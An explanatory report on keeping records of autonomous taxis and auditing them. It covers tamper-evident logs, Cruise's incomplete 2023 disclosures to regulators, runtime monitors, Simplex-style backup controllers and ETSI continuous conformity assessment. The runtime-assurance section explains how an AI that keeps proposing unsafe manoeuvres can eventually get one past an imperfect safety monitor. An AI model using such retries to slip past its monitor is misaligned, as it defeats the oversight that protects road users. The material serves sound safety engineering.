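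The daily totals take almost no space, and they are the only small record that measures exposure. If version A of the software had one collision in 1 million miles and version B had three in 6 million, version B had half the collision rate, which the collision counts alone would not show. But somebody has to choose the categories beforehand. An operator that totals miles by software version and weather cannot later split them by street lighting unless it also kept the taxis' routes and can match them to a map of streetlights.

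The last four rows total about 12 gigabytes a day, less than a thousandth of the raw data. The taxi could also save 20 more clips a day at random times, which would add another 11 gigabytes. These would show ordinary driving and might slowly catch failures that set off no trigger. Suppose the software misses a cyclist, without a collision, once every 1,000 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 taxis would do this ten times a day, but the random clips would catch only about one case every two weeks because they cover 0.8% of driving time.

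The most sensible choice for a fleet seems to be recording totals and object lists continuously, saving detailed clips around triggers, and keeping a random sample to check for what the triggers miss. This leaves out nearly all of the raw data, so its value depends on how well the operator chose the triggers and totals.

### When the data do not explain the error

Suppose the taxi saved the full sensor data from the collision with the cyclist, and the object list shows that the software never detected the bicycle. Investigators would still not know why. In conventional software, they could follow the program line by line to the faulty rule. But a neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers, called weights, set during training, and usually no single weight corresponds to a rule about bicycles.

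The calculation can be written as

y = f(x, s, w)

where x is the sensor data, s is whatever the system has retained from previous moments, w is the set of weights and y is the output. A record of x and y leaves out two of the inputs. To rerun the event, investigators also need s, and they need the operator to have archived w for the version that was running. A version number in the log is useless if the operator has deleted that version. Compressed video can spoil the rerun too, because compression may remove the detail that confused the network.

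A perfect rerun of an autonomous vehicle's vision network reproduces an error but doesn't explain it. If the network missed a cyclist, the cause might be the cyclist's dark coat, the headlights reflecting off the road or the large box on the bicycle. Investigators can edit the images and rerun the network. If it detects the cyclist once the coat is lighter, the coat mattered in this scene. But the coat may matter only when the road is wet, so they have to test combinations, and ten factors that can each be present or absent give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the scene. These tests also would not show why training left the network with this weakness. Finding out may require searching the training data for cyclists in dark coats.

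What investigators can learn from a record depends on the system's design. If separate components detect objects, predict their movements and plan the route, the record can at least show which component failed. Some newer systems use a single AI model for the whole task, from sensor data to driving decisions, and may produce no object list. In October 2026 Japan asked the UN group on automated driving to consider whether these "end-to-end" systems need separate requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of Japan's paper, they can respond flexibly to traffic and rely less on detailed maps, but it is hard to inspect their decisions, reproduce their behaviour or find the root cause of an accident.

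## How can an auditor tell that the records are complete and unaltered?

An operator whose permit depends on its records has a reason to make them look better. Suppose the taxi that hit the cyclist was doing 48 km/h in a 40 km/h zone. The log could mislead an auditor about this in four ways. Someone could edit the entry to show 38 km/h, or delete it. The software might never have written an entry because it did not detect the collision. Or the entry could be unaltered but wrong because a badly calibrated wheel sensor gave the wrong speed.

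Cryptography is good at detecting edits and deletions, but much less useful for detecting events that the system never recorded or readings that were wrong from the start.

The law does not always require cryptographic protection. The EU's AI Act requires systems in its legal "high-risk" category to log events automatically, and the logs must be kept for at least six months. But as Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out, the Act's logging article does not use the word "tamper-proof". Investigators can still compare an unprotected log with other records, so the Help Net Security piece, whose author is developing a tool for signing logs, goes too far in arguing that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it unnoticed. But an honest operator would have no way to prove that it had left such a log alone.

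### Sealing the log

A tamper-evident log is designed to let an auditor detect if any of its entries are later changed or deleted. It relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 32 bytes. The same data always give the same hash, but a change as small as "48" to "38" gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that share a hash if the hash function is sound. An auditor who has kept only the hash of an entry can therefore tell later whether the entry has changed.

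A hash chain extends this protection to the order of the entries. Each new hash covers both the new entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If someone edits or deletes entry 500, the hash at that point and every hash after it change. An auditor who holds the latest hash can recompute the chain from the entries and see that the result no longer matches.

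This works only if the operator cannot change the auditor's copy of the hash. Otherwise the operator can edit entry 500 and recompute the rest of the chain. An ordinary computer can do this for a million short entries in a few seconds. The operator could also delete the last hour of the log, because a shortened chain is still consistent.

Digital signatures can help an auditor detect an altered hash chain. The signer uses a private key to produce a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An operator that holds the private key can also sign an altered chain, so the key has to be kept elsewhere, such as in a sealed chip or with an outside time-stamping service. The service needs only the hash, so the video and location data stay private. If the operator later sent the hash of an altered log, the service would sign it with the new date, and the auditor would see, for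 example, that Monday's log was signed on Thursday.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, 1998), an early paper on secure logging, describes how to protect existing log entries from an intruder who takes over the machine that writes them. The machine protects each entry with a secret key, computes the next key from it with a one-way function, and erases the old key. An intruder who breaks in at 15:00 finds only the current key and cannot work backwards from it to forge entries from 14:00. A trusted machine elsewhere stores the first key and can recompute the others to check the log. The design does not protect entries written after the break-in.

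### Proving one entry among a million

Hash chains are slow to check. If each of the 1,000 taxis logs about 1,000 events a day, the fleet produces about a million entries a day. With 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries of 100 bytes each, the operator would have to hand over about 105 megabytes to prove that an entry from early in the day belongs to the chain, because the proof requires nearly all the later entries. Most of those entries would be unrelated to the collision.

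A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the proof much shorter. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, called the root. With four entries, the calculation is:

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄), root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the entry along with h₄ and h₁₂. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and compares the answer with the root. The auditor needs only one extra hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds just one level. For the fleet's daily log, the proof therefore takes

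log₂(1,048,576) = 20 hashes, or 20 × 32 = 640 bytes

A single tree covering a whole year of such days would need 29 hashes, or 928 bytes.

Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach built a log of this type for *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). By their estimate, a hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that one event was in a log of 80 million, while their prototype needed 3 kilobytes. The prototype could also prove that today's log still contains yesterday's log unchanged. Their design reveals tampering only if auditors keep asking for these proofs.

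The operator then has to publish the root at regular intervals. If it sends the root to the regulator every hour, it can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without being caught, and a day's 24 roots take up 768 bytes. Several parties should receive the same root, because otherwise the operator could keep two versions of the log and give one root to the regulator and another to a court.

Certificate Transparency, a public system, uses Merkle trees to protect websites. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate in which a certification authority vouches for the site. A careless or hacked authority might issue such a certificate to an impostor. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), which replaces a 2013 version, describes public logs where anyone can look for suspect certificates and audit the logs themselves.

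*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, describes a log that issues signed timestamps for certificates. Anyone who has seen a timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log, and a log that cannot supply the proof is not working correctly. Similarly, a driverless taxi could give the police at a crash a signed receipt for its record of the collision.

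Certificate Transparency also offers a way to discourage omissions. Laurie and colleagues write that browsers are eventually meant to refuse any certificate that does not appear in a log, which would force certificate authorities to log every certificate they issue. A regulator could similarly require that no taxi trip begin until the log has issued a receipt for it. But this works only for planned events, because a collision can happen without a receipt.

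### Events and errors that a seal cannot reveal

If the software never detected a cyclist, the cyclist may be missing from the log even though every hash matches. If a sensor gives the wrong speed, the seal preserves that error. Several other checks can help with these problems, but none solves them completely.

The simplest way to reveal missing entries is for each taxi to number its entries. If the central log contains entries 8,114 and 8,116 from one taxi, entry 8,115 was lost or removed, perhaps before it reached the central log and its hash chain. But an event that the software did not detect never gets a number, so it leaves no gap in the sequence.

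A taxi can also send a heartbeat, a short message at fixed intervals to confirm that the recorder is running. If it sends one every ten seconds, four minutes of silence means the recorder was off, broken or out of contact. A taxi that was only in a tunnel can send its stored messages afterwards, so the operator should have to explain any gap that remains. If the heartbeat includes the odometer reading, an auditor can also check whether the log covers the full distance driven. If the odometer rises by 200 km on a day when the log covers 180 km, the record of 20 km of driving is missing.

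Trusted hardware can protect readings closer to their source. A chip in the sensor signs each reading with a key that the operator cannot extract, so software elsewhere in the taxi cannot change the reading without invalidating the signature. The chip would still sign an image from a muddy lens. It also adds to the cost of every vehicle, and the regulator has to trust the company that made it.

Records from outside the company offer the best check on missing events, because the operator does not control them. Police reports, insurance claims and road cameras can all reveal a collision that is absent from the log. Suppose the operator logs 180 collisions in a year, while the police have reports of 40 collisions involving the same taxis, 36 of which are in the log. If the operator has logged the same share of the collisions that the police do not know about, the true total is about

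180 × 40 / 36 = 200

That would leave 20 collisions out of the log, including the four that the police know about. The real number is probably higher, because serious crashes are more likely both to involve the police and to be logged. Near misses usually leave no outside record, so finding them may require random audits of live operation.

Regulators already use outside sources. In October 2023, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into how Cruise's driverless taxis behaved around pedestrians, listing four incidents. According to an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, the company had reported two of them, and the other two had appeared only on social media. Cruise did not necessarily break the reporting rules, which cover only specified crashes.

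### What Cruise recorded and what it disclosed

One incident Cruise had reported led to a dispute over disclosure, even though the vehicle had recorded it well. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It then moved forward about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 miles an hour, dragging her underneath.

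Cruise's filing contains an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and its owner General Motors had hired, and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The taxi saved a 45-second video from nine cameras, along with the speed of each wheel. The woman's legs were visible in one camera view from the collision until the final stop. But the driving software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. The taxi stopped only because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the system treated as a fault.

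A tamper-evident log would have preserved the false conclusion about a side collision as securely as the video and wheel speeds. Exponent could identify the error because the taxi had recorded all three.

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise employee told colleagues that the taxi had probably moved with the pedestrian underneath. Staff received the full video at 6:28. More than 100 employees had the information before the company met regulators that day.

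In a video call with NHTSA that morning, Cruise staff tried to play the full video, but the connection was poor and the regulators did not see the dragging. Nobody from Cruise mentioned it. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. Less than an hour later, it submitted a written report that left out the dragging, although NHTSA had asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on the form. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a second report about a week later left it out too. Cruise first included it in a report on 3 November.

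The California DMV, however, said in its *Order of Suspension* (2023) that the footage it saw on 3 October ended when the taxi first stopped, and that it learned about the later movement from another agency. A Cruise spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the company had shown the DMV the complete video several times, but the California Highway Patrol, which had also attended the meeting, supported the DMV's account.

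Cruise's security analysts examined the presenter's computer but could not determine which version of the video he had played. Quinn Emanuel, which had not interviewed the regulators, concluded that he had probably played the full video, but that connection problems may well have hidden the dragging. The firm also found that nobody from Cruise had told the DMV about the dragging.

The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, heard about the crash by telephone. According to its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), which set out the allegations against Cruise, a Cruise employee said the taxi had stopped immediately on impact. The commission asked for video on 5 October and received the full version two weeks later.

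Nobody accused Cruise of altering the taxi's data. Its staff had made clips of 4, 12, 14 and 21 seconds from genuine footage, all ending before the taxi dragged the pedestrian. A Merkle proof could confirm that such a clip came from the original recording, but the clip would still be misleading. If the recorder had hashed each second of video as a separate entry and published the number of entries, the regulators could have seen that more footage followed. If Cruise had given the DMV the file's hash at their meeting, that would have settled which version Cruise meant to show, but not how much of it appeared on the regulators' screens.

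Cruise filed a written report that omitted details the form explicitly requested. NHTSA had the full video within a day, but that did not excuse the omission. Cruise had planned to let the "video speak for itself" and then answer questions, which left regulators to discover the most important fact for themselves. One Cruise executive said that the agency could have asked about it. In its ruling, the California Public Utilities Commission noted that a company can break its rule against misleading the commission by leaving out essential facts, even if it does not intend to mislead.

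The California DMV acted first, suspending Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on 24 October 2023. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave no end date. In its suspension order, the DMV cited both the danger of the taxi's behaviour and the misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, Chapman reported for the Associated Press in *NHTSA* (2024).

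The fines came later:

- The Public Utilities Commission's penalty was $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information. Claims Journal (2024) describes this as the maximum. Cruise had first offered $75,000, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response*.
- NHTSA's order of September 2024 imposed a $1.5 million penalty. It also required two years of regular reports on mileage, software updates, traffic violations and the measures Cruise used to judge safety.
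- In November 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

These payments total about $2.1 million. Losing the permits probably cost Cruise more, because it could no longer run driverless taxis in California.

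Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators. But under the later agreement, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The charge concerned the written report, while the law firm's finding about intent mainly concerned the meetings.

### Three ways for an authority to see the data

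The regulators all depended on Cruise for information. An authority can get data from the operator's reports, from inspecting records on demand, or from a live feed or a copy held by a third party. The table compares these methods.

| Form of access | Main cost | Weak point | In the Cruise case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from the operator | Staff time, mostly the operator's | The operator chooses the facts and the wording | Two reports to NHTSA left out the dragging |
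| Inspection on demand | Storage for the operator, expert staff for the authority | The authority must know what to ask for, and ask before the data are deleted | The DMV received the full video 11 days after the crash |
| Live feed or third-party copy | Data transfer, storage, security and analysts | It contains only what the vehicle sends, and somebody has to examine it | An authority could have had the video by the next morning |

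Reports are the easiest records to collect, and they can cover the whole fleet. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* requires operators to report more about incidents and vehicles that stop in the road. But operators still control their answers, even on more detailed forms. When Cruise reviewed its earlier reports to NHTSA, it found four more that needed further details, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

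Inspection gives the authority the underlying evidence. After the October meeting, the DMV asked Cruise for the footage from all nine cameras. The request covered much more than the 45-second video, running from 60 seconds before the taxi hit the pedestrian until the police told the company's remote assistant to disable the driving system. The DMV knew to ask because another agency had told it about the dragging. Published Merkle roots would make such inspections more reliable, because the operator could not rewrite the log between the crash and the request.

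A live feed removes the wait, but its cost depends on how much data it carries. If each of the 1,000 taxis sent its daily 12 gigabytes of saved records, the authority would receive 12 terabytes a day, whereas the time-stamped events alone would total about 100 megabytes. A third party could store the larger files and release them after a crash, although it may hesitate to upset an operator that pays its fees. A central copy is also an attractive target for hackers because it shows where passengers have been.

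A sensible compromise would be to send the authority the events and hourly roots automatically, and give it the right to obtain the detailed recordings within a fixed time, perhaps 24 hours. The operator should still have to describe every serious incident in writing and name a person responsible for the description. Otherwise, an operator could send thousands of files and later argue, as Cruise's staff did about the video, that the regulator already had the information.

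## How is a running system checked, and how does a check become a verdict on conformity?

Even a complete, unaltered record has to be compared with what should have happened. Some comparisons must run on board within a fraction of a second, because the result is of little use after a collision. Others need weeks of data from a whole fleet, and under some schemes their results determine whether the system keeps its certificate.

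### A rule the taxi can check while driving

Suppose the example taxis must follow this rule: if an obstacle ahead is nearer than 15 metres, braking starts within half a second. Engineers can write such rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for how measured quantities may change over time:

G ( d < 15 → F[0, 0.5] b ≥ 3 )

d is the distance to the obstacle in metres, and b is the braking in metres per second squared. A b value of 3 counts as the start of braking. G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and F[0, 0.5] means "at some moment within the next half second".

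The table shows a short trace, sampled ten times a second, for two taxis that each approach an obstacle at 7 metres a second.

| Time (seconds) | Distance (metres) | Braking, taxi A | Braking, taxi B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 16.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 14.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 14.0 to 11.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 11.2 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 10.5 | 4 | 4 |

The distance first falls below 15 metres at 0.2 seconds, so braking must reach 3 by 0.7 seconds. Taxi A passes and taxi B fails, although B brakes just as hard a tenth of a second later.

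*RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a software library that turns such formulas into runtime monitors, which also calculate the margin by which a rule is met or missed, called robustness. Taxi A's braking exceeded the required level by 1 within the half second, while taxi B's fell short by 2. The standard calculation would give B a margin of only −0.3, because the rule would not yet have applied if the obstacle had been 0.3 metres further away. To judge the taxi and not its surroundings, the library can hold the inputs fixed and measure only the response, which gives −2.

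A monitor cannot determine at 0.2 seconds whether the taxi will brake in time. The library therefore postpones the verdict until the half second is over. That works for counting violations, but the verdict may come too late to prevent a collision.

A taxi on an empty road also satisfies the rule, because the rule never applies. If the software misses a cyclist, the check passes for the same reason. An operator that reports 100% compliance should therefore also report how often the rule applied. Yamaguchi and colleagues' library can identify passes in which the rule never applied.

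The rule itself may also be too weak. At 50 km/h, a taxi that waits the full half second travels about 7 metres before it brakes. Even if it brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared, it needs another 16 metres to stop. It could obey the rule and still hit an obstacle that appeared 15 metres ahead.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

Runtime assurance adds a backup that can take over when a monitor signals a problem. *GURU* (2026) traces the idea to the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001 and others have since applied to flight control and spacecraft. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes the architecture's three parts. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally drives the machine, although nobody has shown that it is safe. A second controller is simple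 enough for engineers to analyse, and may do little more than stop the machine. A monitor selects which of the two is in control.

The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still recover. If the backup's only job is to stop the taxi, the switching distance is at least

d = vt + v² / 2a

where v is the speed, t is the time the switch takes and a is the braking. With a switch that takes 0.2 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the distance is about 5 metres at 25 km/h and 19 metres at 50 km/h. If a slippery road halves the braking, the 19 metres become 35.

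Nesti and colleagues tested the approach on a motorised pendulum that must stay upright and on a small rover. For the pendulum, they calculated a cautious estimate of the positions and speeds from which the backup could restore balance. The rover's surroundings were too varied for such a calculation, so they used a safety envelope, which can limit speed and how close the rover gets to obstacles. In both cases the backup prevented failures that the neural network would have caused. They also ran the two controllers in isolated parts of the same chip, so that a fault in the network's software or a cyberattack on it would not disable the backup. Control could still pass back and forth so often that the machine becomes unstable.

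*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes the purpose of runtime assurance as limiting what the learned controller is allowed to do. Runtime assurance doesn't make the neural network itself verifiable, but it is attractive for software that changes often, because engineers could replace the network without repeating the whole safety argument.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove when this works and show how it can fail. Suppose a monitor wrongly approves 5% of unsafe manoeuvres, and the AI proposes another one whenever the monitor rejects its last. If the AI makes ten proposals, all unsafe, and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is

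1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

With 50 proposals, the chance rises to 92%. Retrying is enough to cause this, even if the AI is not trying to defeat the monitor. Wan and colleagues propose that the monitor work out the full set of safe manoeuvres before it considers any proposal. The error rate then applies to the set as a whole, so extra attempts do not increase it.

A monitor also cannot make up for missing information. Suppose its sensors give the same readings on a dry road and on black ice, and driving at 50 km/h is safe only on the dry road. For such a pair of situations, Wan and colleagues prove that

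α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α is the chance that the monitor permits something unsafe, β is the chance that it fails to permit normal driving where that would be safe, and δ measures how well the readings distinguish the two situations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Here δ is 0. If the monitor is to permit 50 km/h on ice no more than 1% of the time, it must refuse it on dry roads at least 99% of the time. A better sensor would help, but a stricter threshold would not.

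The backup's action must be safe too. In Abeywickrama and colleagues' example, a nuclear inspection robot slows down above one radiation level and halts above a higher one. Halting makes sense for a robot in an empty store, but not for a taxi on a level crossing. Pulling over is usually a sensible response to a minor collision, but the Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian while doing so.

### Slower checks tied to the safety case

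A runtime monitor checks one vehicle at one moment. Operators can use safety performance indicators to find out whether a whole fleet is still as safe as claimed in its safety case. These indicators appear in UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating autonomous products. Each is a measured quantity with a threshold, chosen to show whether a claim in the safety case still holds.

For the taxis, the claim might be that they miss no more than 4% of pedestrians at night. The rise to 6% in the street-lamp example would breach that threshold. The operator would not have needed to predict the change in lighting, because the indicator measures its effect. But the operator needs another way to identify the pedestrians the software missed, perhaps a second type of sensor or people who review a random sample of clips. The operator also needs enough data to distinguish a real rise from chance variation.

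Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) write in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* that engineers often choose what to monitor by judgement or use whatever data are available. The paper proposes going through the safety case one claim at a time and asking what evidence from operation would defeat that claim. For each answer, engineers decide what to monitor, how to judge it and what should trigger a response.

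In their example, an autonomous vehicle's safety case claims that the object detector meets its safety requirement. Poor performance on the road would defeat the claim, so the operator counts missed detections across the fleet. Another claim is that the vehicle used in tests represents the vehicles in service. A later change to the vehicles could defeat this claim, so its monitor is a procedure for reporting changes. Bug reports and software updates can also count as evidence against a claim.

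The method gives a reason for each monitor and lets a reviewer see which claims have no monitor. It still relies on engineers to foresee how a claim might fail. Broad indicators such as missed detections are useful partly because they can reveal problems whose causes nobody foresaw.

Abeywickrama and colleagues propose labelling each claim in advance with the estimated effort needed to renew its evidence. When several claims come into doubt at once, engineers could then prioritise them by effort and importance to safety, repeating easy automated checks immediately and planning a careful manual review for the most serious claims.

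### From measurements to a conformity status

A breached indicator may cast doubt on a company's own safety case without affecting any certificate. The fullest published method for making that connection is ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a technical specification from January that applies to AI systems in general. It has six steps:

1. **Scoping.** The provider gathers the laws, standards and internal policies that apply to the system into one document. If they conflict, the law comes first.
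2. **Operationalization.** The provider turns each requirement into something measurable. For the taxis, a requirement for accuracy might lead to the risk of missing a pedestrian, then to the 4% limit, and finally to a procedure for measuring misses every week. The provider records these choices in a file that also configures the assessment software.
3. **Evidence gathering.** Software collects logs, test results and other data. It does so on a schedule, whenever the provider deploys a new model, and after events such as drift or a security problem.
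4. **Comparison with thresholds.** Software compares the measurements with the limits in the file and lists any breaches.
5. **Status update.** The system receives a conformity status if its results match the limits. Otherwise, the status must change or be revoked.
6. **Follow-up.** The provider corrects the problem, and the next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked.

The provider completes the first two steps before the assessment begins and revises them when the system or its requirements change significantly. The other four steps repeat, whereas conventional audits typically take place every six to twelve months, according to *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* by Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute. The institute has an interest in the comparison because it played a key role in writing the specification.

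ETSI defines three roles. The auditee, usually the company that provides the system, chooses the measurements and carries them out. The auditing party judges the evidence. The attesting entity announces the result to customers, authorities and others.

The verdict's independence depends on who fills these roles. In self-assessment, the provider fills all three. On the third-party path, an outside auditor examines the provider's results and usually announces its own conclusion. On the certification path, an accredited certification body audits results from either of the other paths, then issues, refuses or revokes a certificate.

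The certification body could also connect its own software to the provider's evidence and let the software renew or revoke the certificate automatically. ETSI calls this a "living certificate". The provider would be liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for applying the decision rules correctly. Like the imagined taxi permit, the certificate could lapse by itself, but the legal right to drive would not necessarily lapse with it.

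The specification also covers products with parts from several companies. A taxi operator that buys detection software from a supplier could have its own assessment automatically check the supplier's current conformity status. The operator would not need to inspect the supplier's model, but any mistake in the supplier's assessment would also affect the operator's.

### Measuring drift

One of ETSI's worked examples uses the population stability index, a common measure of how far the distribution of some quantity has moved from a reference. The analyst divides the data into categories and calculates

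PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the share of the reference data in category i, aᵢ is the share of the current data, and Σ means adding up the results for all categories. If nothing has changed, the index is 0.

In the street-lamp example, 90% of the pedestrians the taxis met at night were at first on lit streets and 10% on unlit ones. After the change, the split was 50% to 50%:

PSI = (0.5 − 0.9) ln(0.5 / 0.9) + (0.5 − 0.1) ln(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ 0.24 + 0.64 = 0.88

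ETSI repeats a common rule of thumb that values below 0.1 indicate stability, values from 0.1 to 0.25 indicate moderate drift, and higher values indicate major drift. By that standard, the change in lighting was very large.

In ETSI's example, an invented company's AI model predicts the next week's sales of thousands of products for an online retailer. Every day, software calculates an index of how much current data differ from the training data, and the company has set a limit of 0.20. In the first week of August 2025, the index reaches 0.27 and has been above the limit for three days in a row. The model's status becomes "non-conformant (temporary)". Under the repair plan, the company has until 15 August to retrain the model on recent data and change how it scales the inputs. The plan does not include switching the model off, so the new status in effect requires the company to repair it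 by the deadline.

Such a delay may be reasonable for sales forecasts, where the main risk is too much or too little stock, but it could be dangerous for a taxi that fails to detect pedestrians. A conformity scheme for high-risk systems therefore also needs to state what a system may do while it is non-conformant.

Drift is also not always harmful. If the share of pedestrians on unlit streets had instead fallen from 50% to 10%, the index would again be 0.88, but the taxis would miss fewer pedestrians. ETSI's sales example includes no measure of forecast error, so the model would have lost its status even if its forecasts were still accurate.

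The index can also stay at 0 while danger increases, as it might if pedestrians became more willing to step out in front of the taxis. The result depends on the choice of categories. If the taxi operator does not separate lit streets from unlit ones, the index does not reflect the change in lighting. Merging categories can lower the index but never raise it, so a provider that wants a good result has a reason to use only a few.

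Drift measures are still useful as early warnings because they don't require anyone to know the correct answer for each case. An operator can calculate the index for lighting overnight, while counting missed pedestrians may take weeks. A high value could sensibly trigger a closer look at actual errors, which would then mainly determine the conformity status.

### What a "conformant" status can leave out

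ETSI's other worked example shows how much the verdict depends on the provider's choices. An AI assistant summarises customers' support requests, and no readable personal data may appear in its answers or logs. The provider turns this requirement into a limit of 0.5% of answers and log entries. The software finds personal data in 0.3% of them, which would be 3,000 apparent leaks in a million, so the assistant is "conformant".

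The provider set a limit above zero because detection software raises false alarms, which would make a limit of zero impractical. But the 0.3% does not show how many of the detected leaks were real. The requirement was no leaks at all, whereas the status means only that detected leaks stayed below a level the provider considered acceptable.

ETSI does restrict these choices. The provider must justify each threshold by the system's intended use, setting and level of risk, and must document how uncertain the measurements are. An outside auditor may check or formally accept the choices, but self-assessment requires no outside review. ETSI also allows a provider to accept a risk, which removes it from the assessment. The software only applies the choices it is given, so for high-risk systems an independent body should at least approve the metrics, thresholds and accepted risks before the automatic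 checks begin.

Some legal requirements are hard to measure. For example, the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. A provider could count how often human supervisors intervene, but a low number might mean that the system works well or that nobody is paying attention. ETSI includes only requirements that can be turned into metrics, yet it also expects the assessment to cover the essential legal requirements. If an essential requirement has no good metric, the provider must choose a poor one or leave a gap. An auditor could fill the gap by interviewing supervisors and watching them work, as in a conventional audit.

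The provider also controls much of the evidence. Knoblauch and Großmann (2023) raise this concern in *Towards a Risk-Based Continuous Auditing-Based Certification for Machine Learning*, which describes a forerunner of the ETSI method. They propose that the auditor inspect the measurement software, record its hash and seal it. If the provider alters the set-up, the auditor has to check it again. Frequent changes could therefore bring back some of the delay that continuous auditing is meant to avoid. Großmann now chairs the AI group of the ETSI committee behind the specification (Help Net Security, *Audits for AI systems that keep changing*).

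ETSI acknowledges that the AI Act does not require its method, so following the specification is voluntary for now. ETSI presents continuous assessment as a good way to meet the Act's aims and expects that future European standards supporting the Act will probably call for something similar.

### Evidence from trials

The earliest test that Knoblauch and Großmann describe involved cloud security. Two services for exchanging sensitive data between banks and regulators supplied evidence automatically, and a certification body issued a certificate when the evaluation succeeded. Because the services were built differently, the software needed a separate way to collect evidence from each. The pilot covered only some of the security requirements. Knoblauch and Großmann concede that the approach still needed human judgement and that automation had left out some aspects of quality.

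*Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems* (Knoblauch and Shrestha, 2025) describes a proof of concept closer to high-risk uses. It assessed an AI system that was trained on radiology images and answers questions about medical images. The requirements came from part of a questionnaire on AI in medical devices by IG-NB, a group of German notified bodies (organisations that assess such devices before sale).

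The exercise illustrates how an assessor can use continuous auditing to apply medical guidelines to an AI system. It used only part of the questionnaire, so it does not establish that the rest can be automated. It also could not show whether continuous auditing protects patients, because that would require comparing monitored and unmonitored systems in use.

Even the full questionnaire would not have established conformity with the AI Act. In a later version, Team-NB (2024), a European association of notified bodies, left the Act's specific requirements for a future revision, although it noted considerable overlap with existing rules.

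### Authorisations that expire or can be revoked

ETSI's method produces a verdict on whether a system meets its requirements. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a digital licence that would state whether a particular system may operate in a particular place for a particular purpose. Hospitals, insurers and regulators could check the licence automatically.

An assessor would score each deployment from 0 to 100 on five measures: risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, human control, and auditability. Each score would have to reach a threshold that depends on the country and the use, so good accuracy, for example, could not make up for a missing shutdown mechanism. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's margin of error would also have to reach the threshold. These thresholds make sense only if higher scores for risk and third-party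 effects mean less harm, but Saparning defines both as amounts of harm.

A successful applicant would receive a digitally signed certificate listing the system's permitted use, any conditions, an expiry date, the certificate's revocation status and a hash of the evidence behind the decision. The issuer could suspend or revoke the certificate if a serious incident occurred, the evidence proved inaccurate or incomplete, the system changed beyond its approved scope, or regulators raised the thresholds. A public log would record each revocation, much as Certificate Transparency records website certificates.

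A certificate might allow the taxis to carry passengers on lit streets in one city while running one software version. Each taxi could check the certificate before starting a trip. If the operator installed new software outside the approved scope, the taxis would have no valid certificate and would stay parked.

Revoking a taxi's certificate can be fast, but it works only if somebody notices the problem and the message reaches the taxi. An expiry date works even if the taxi is offline or the regulator has noticed nothing. A certificate valid for 24 hours would limit the effect of a missed revocation to one day, but a fault at the issuing authority could then stop every taxi in the city. A taxi whose certificate expires on a motorway also needs permission to finish its trip or reach a safe place.

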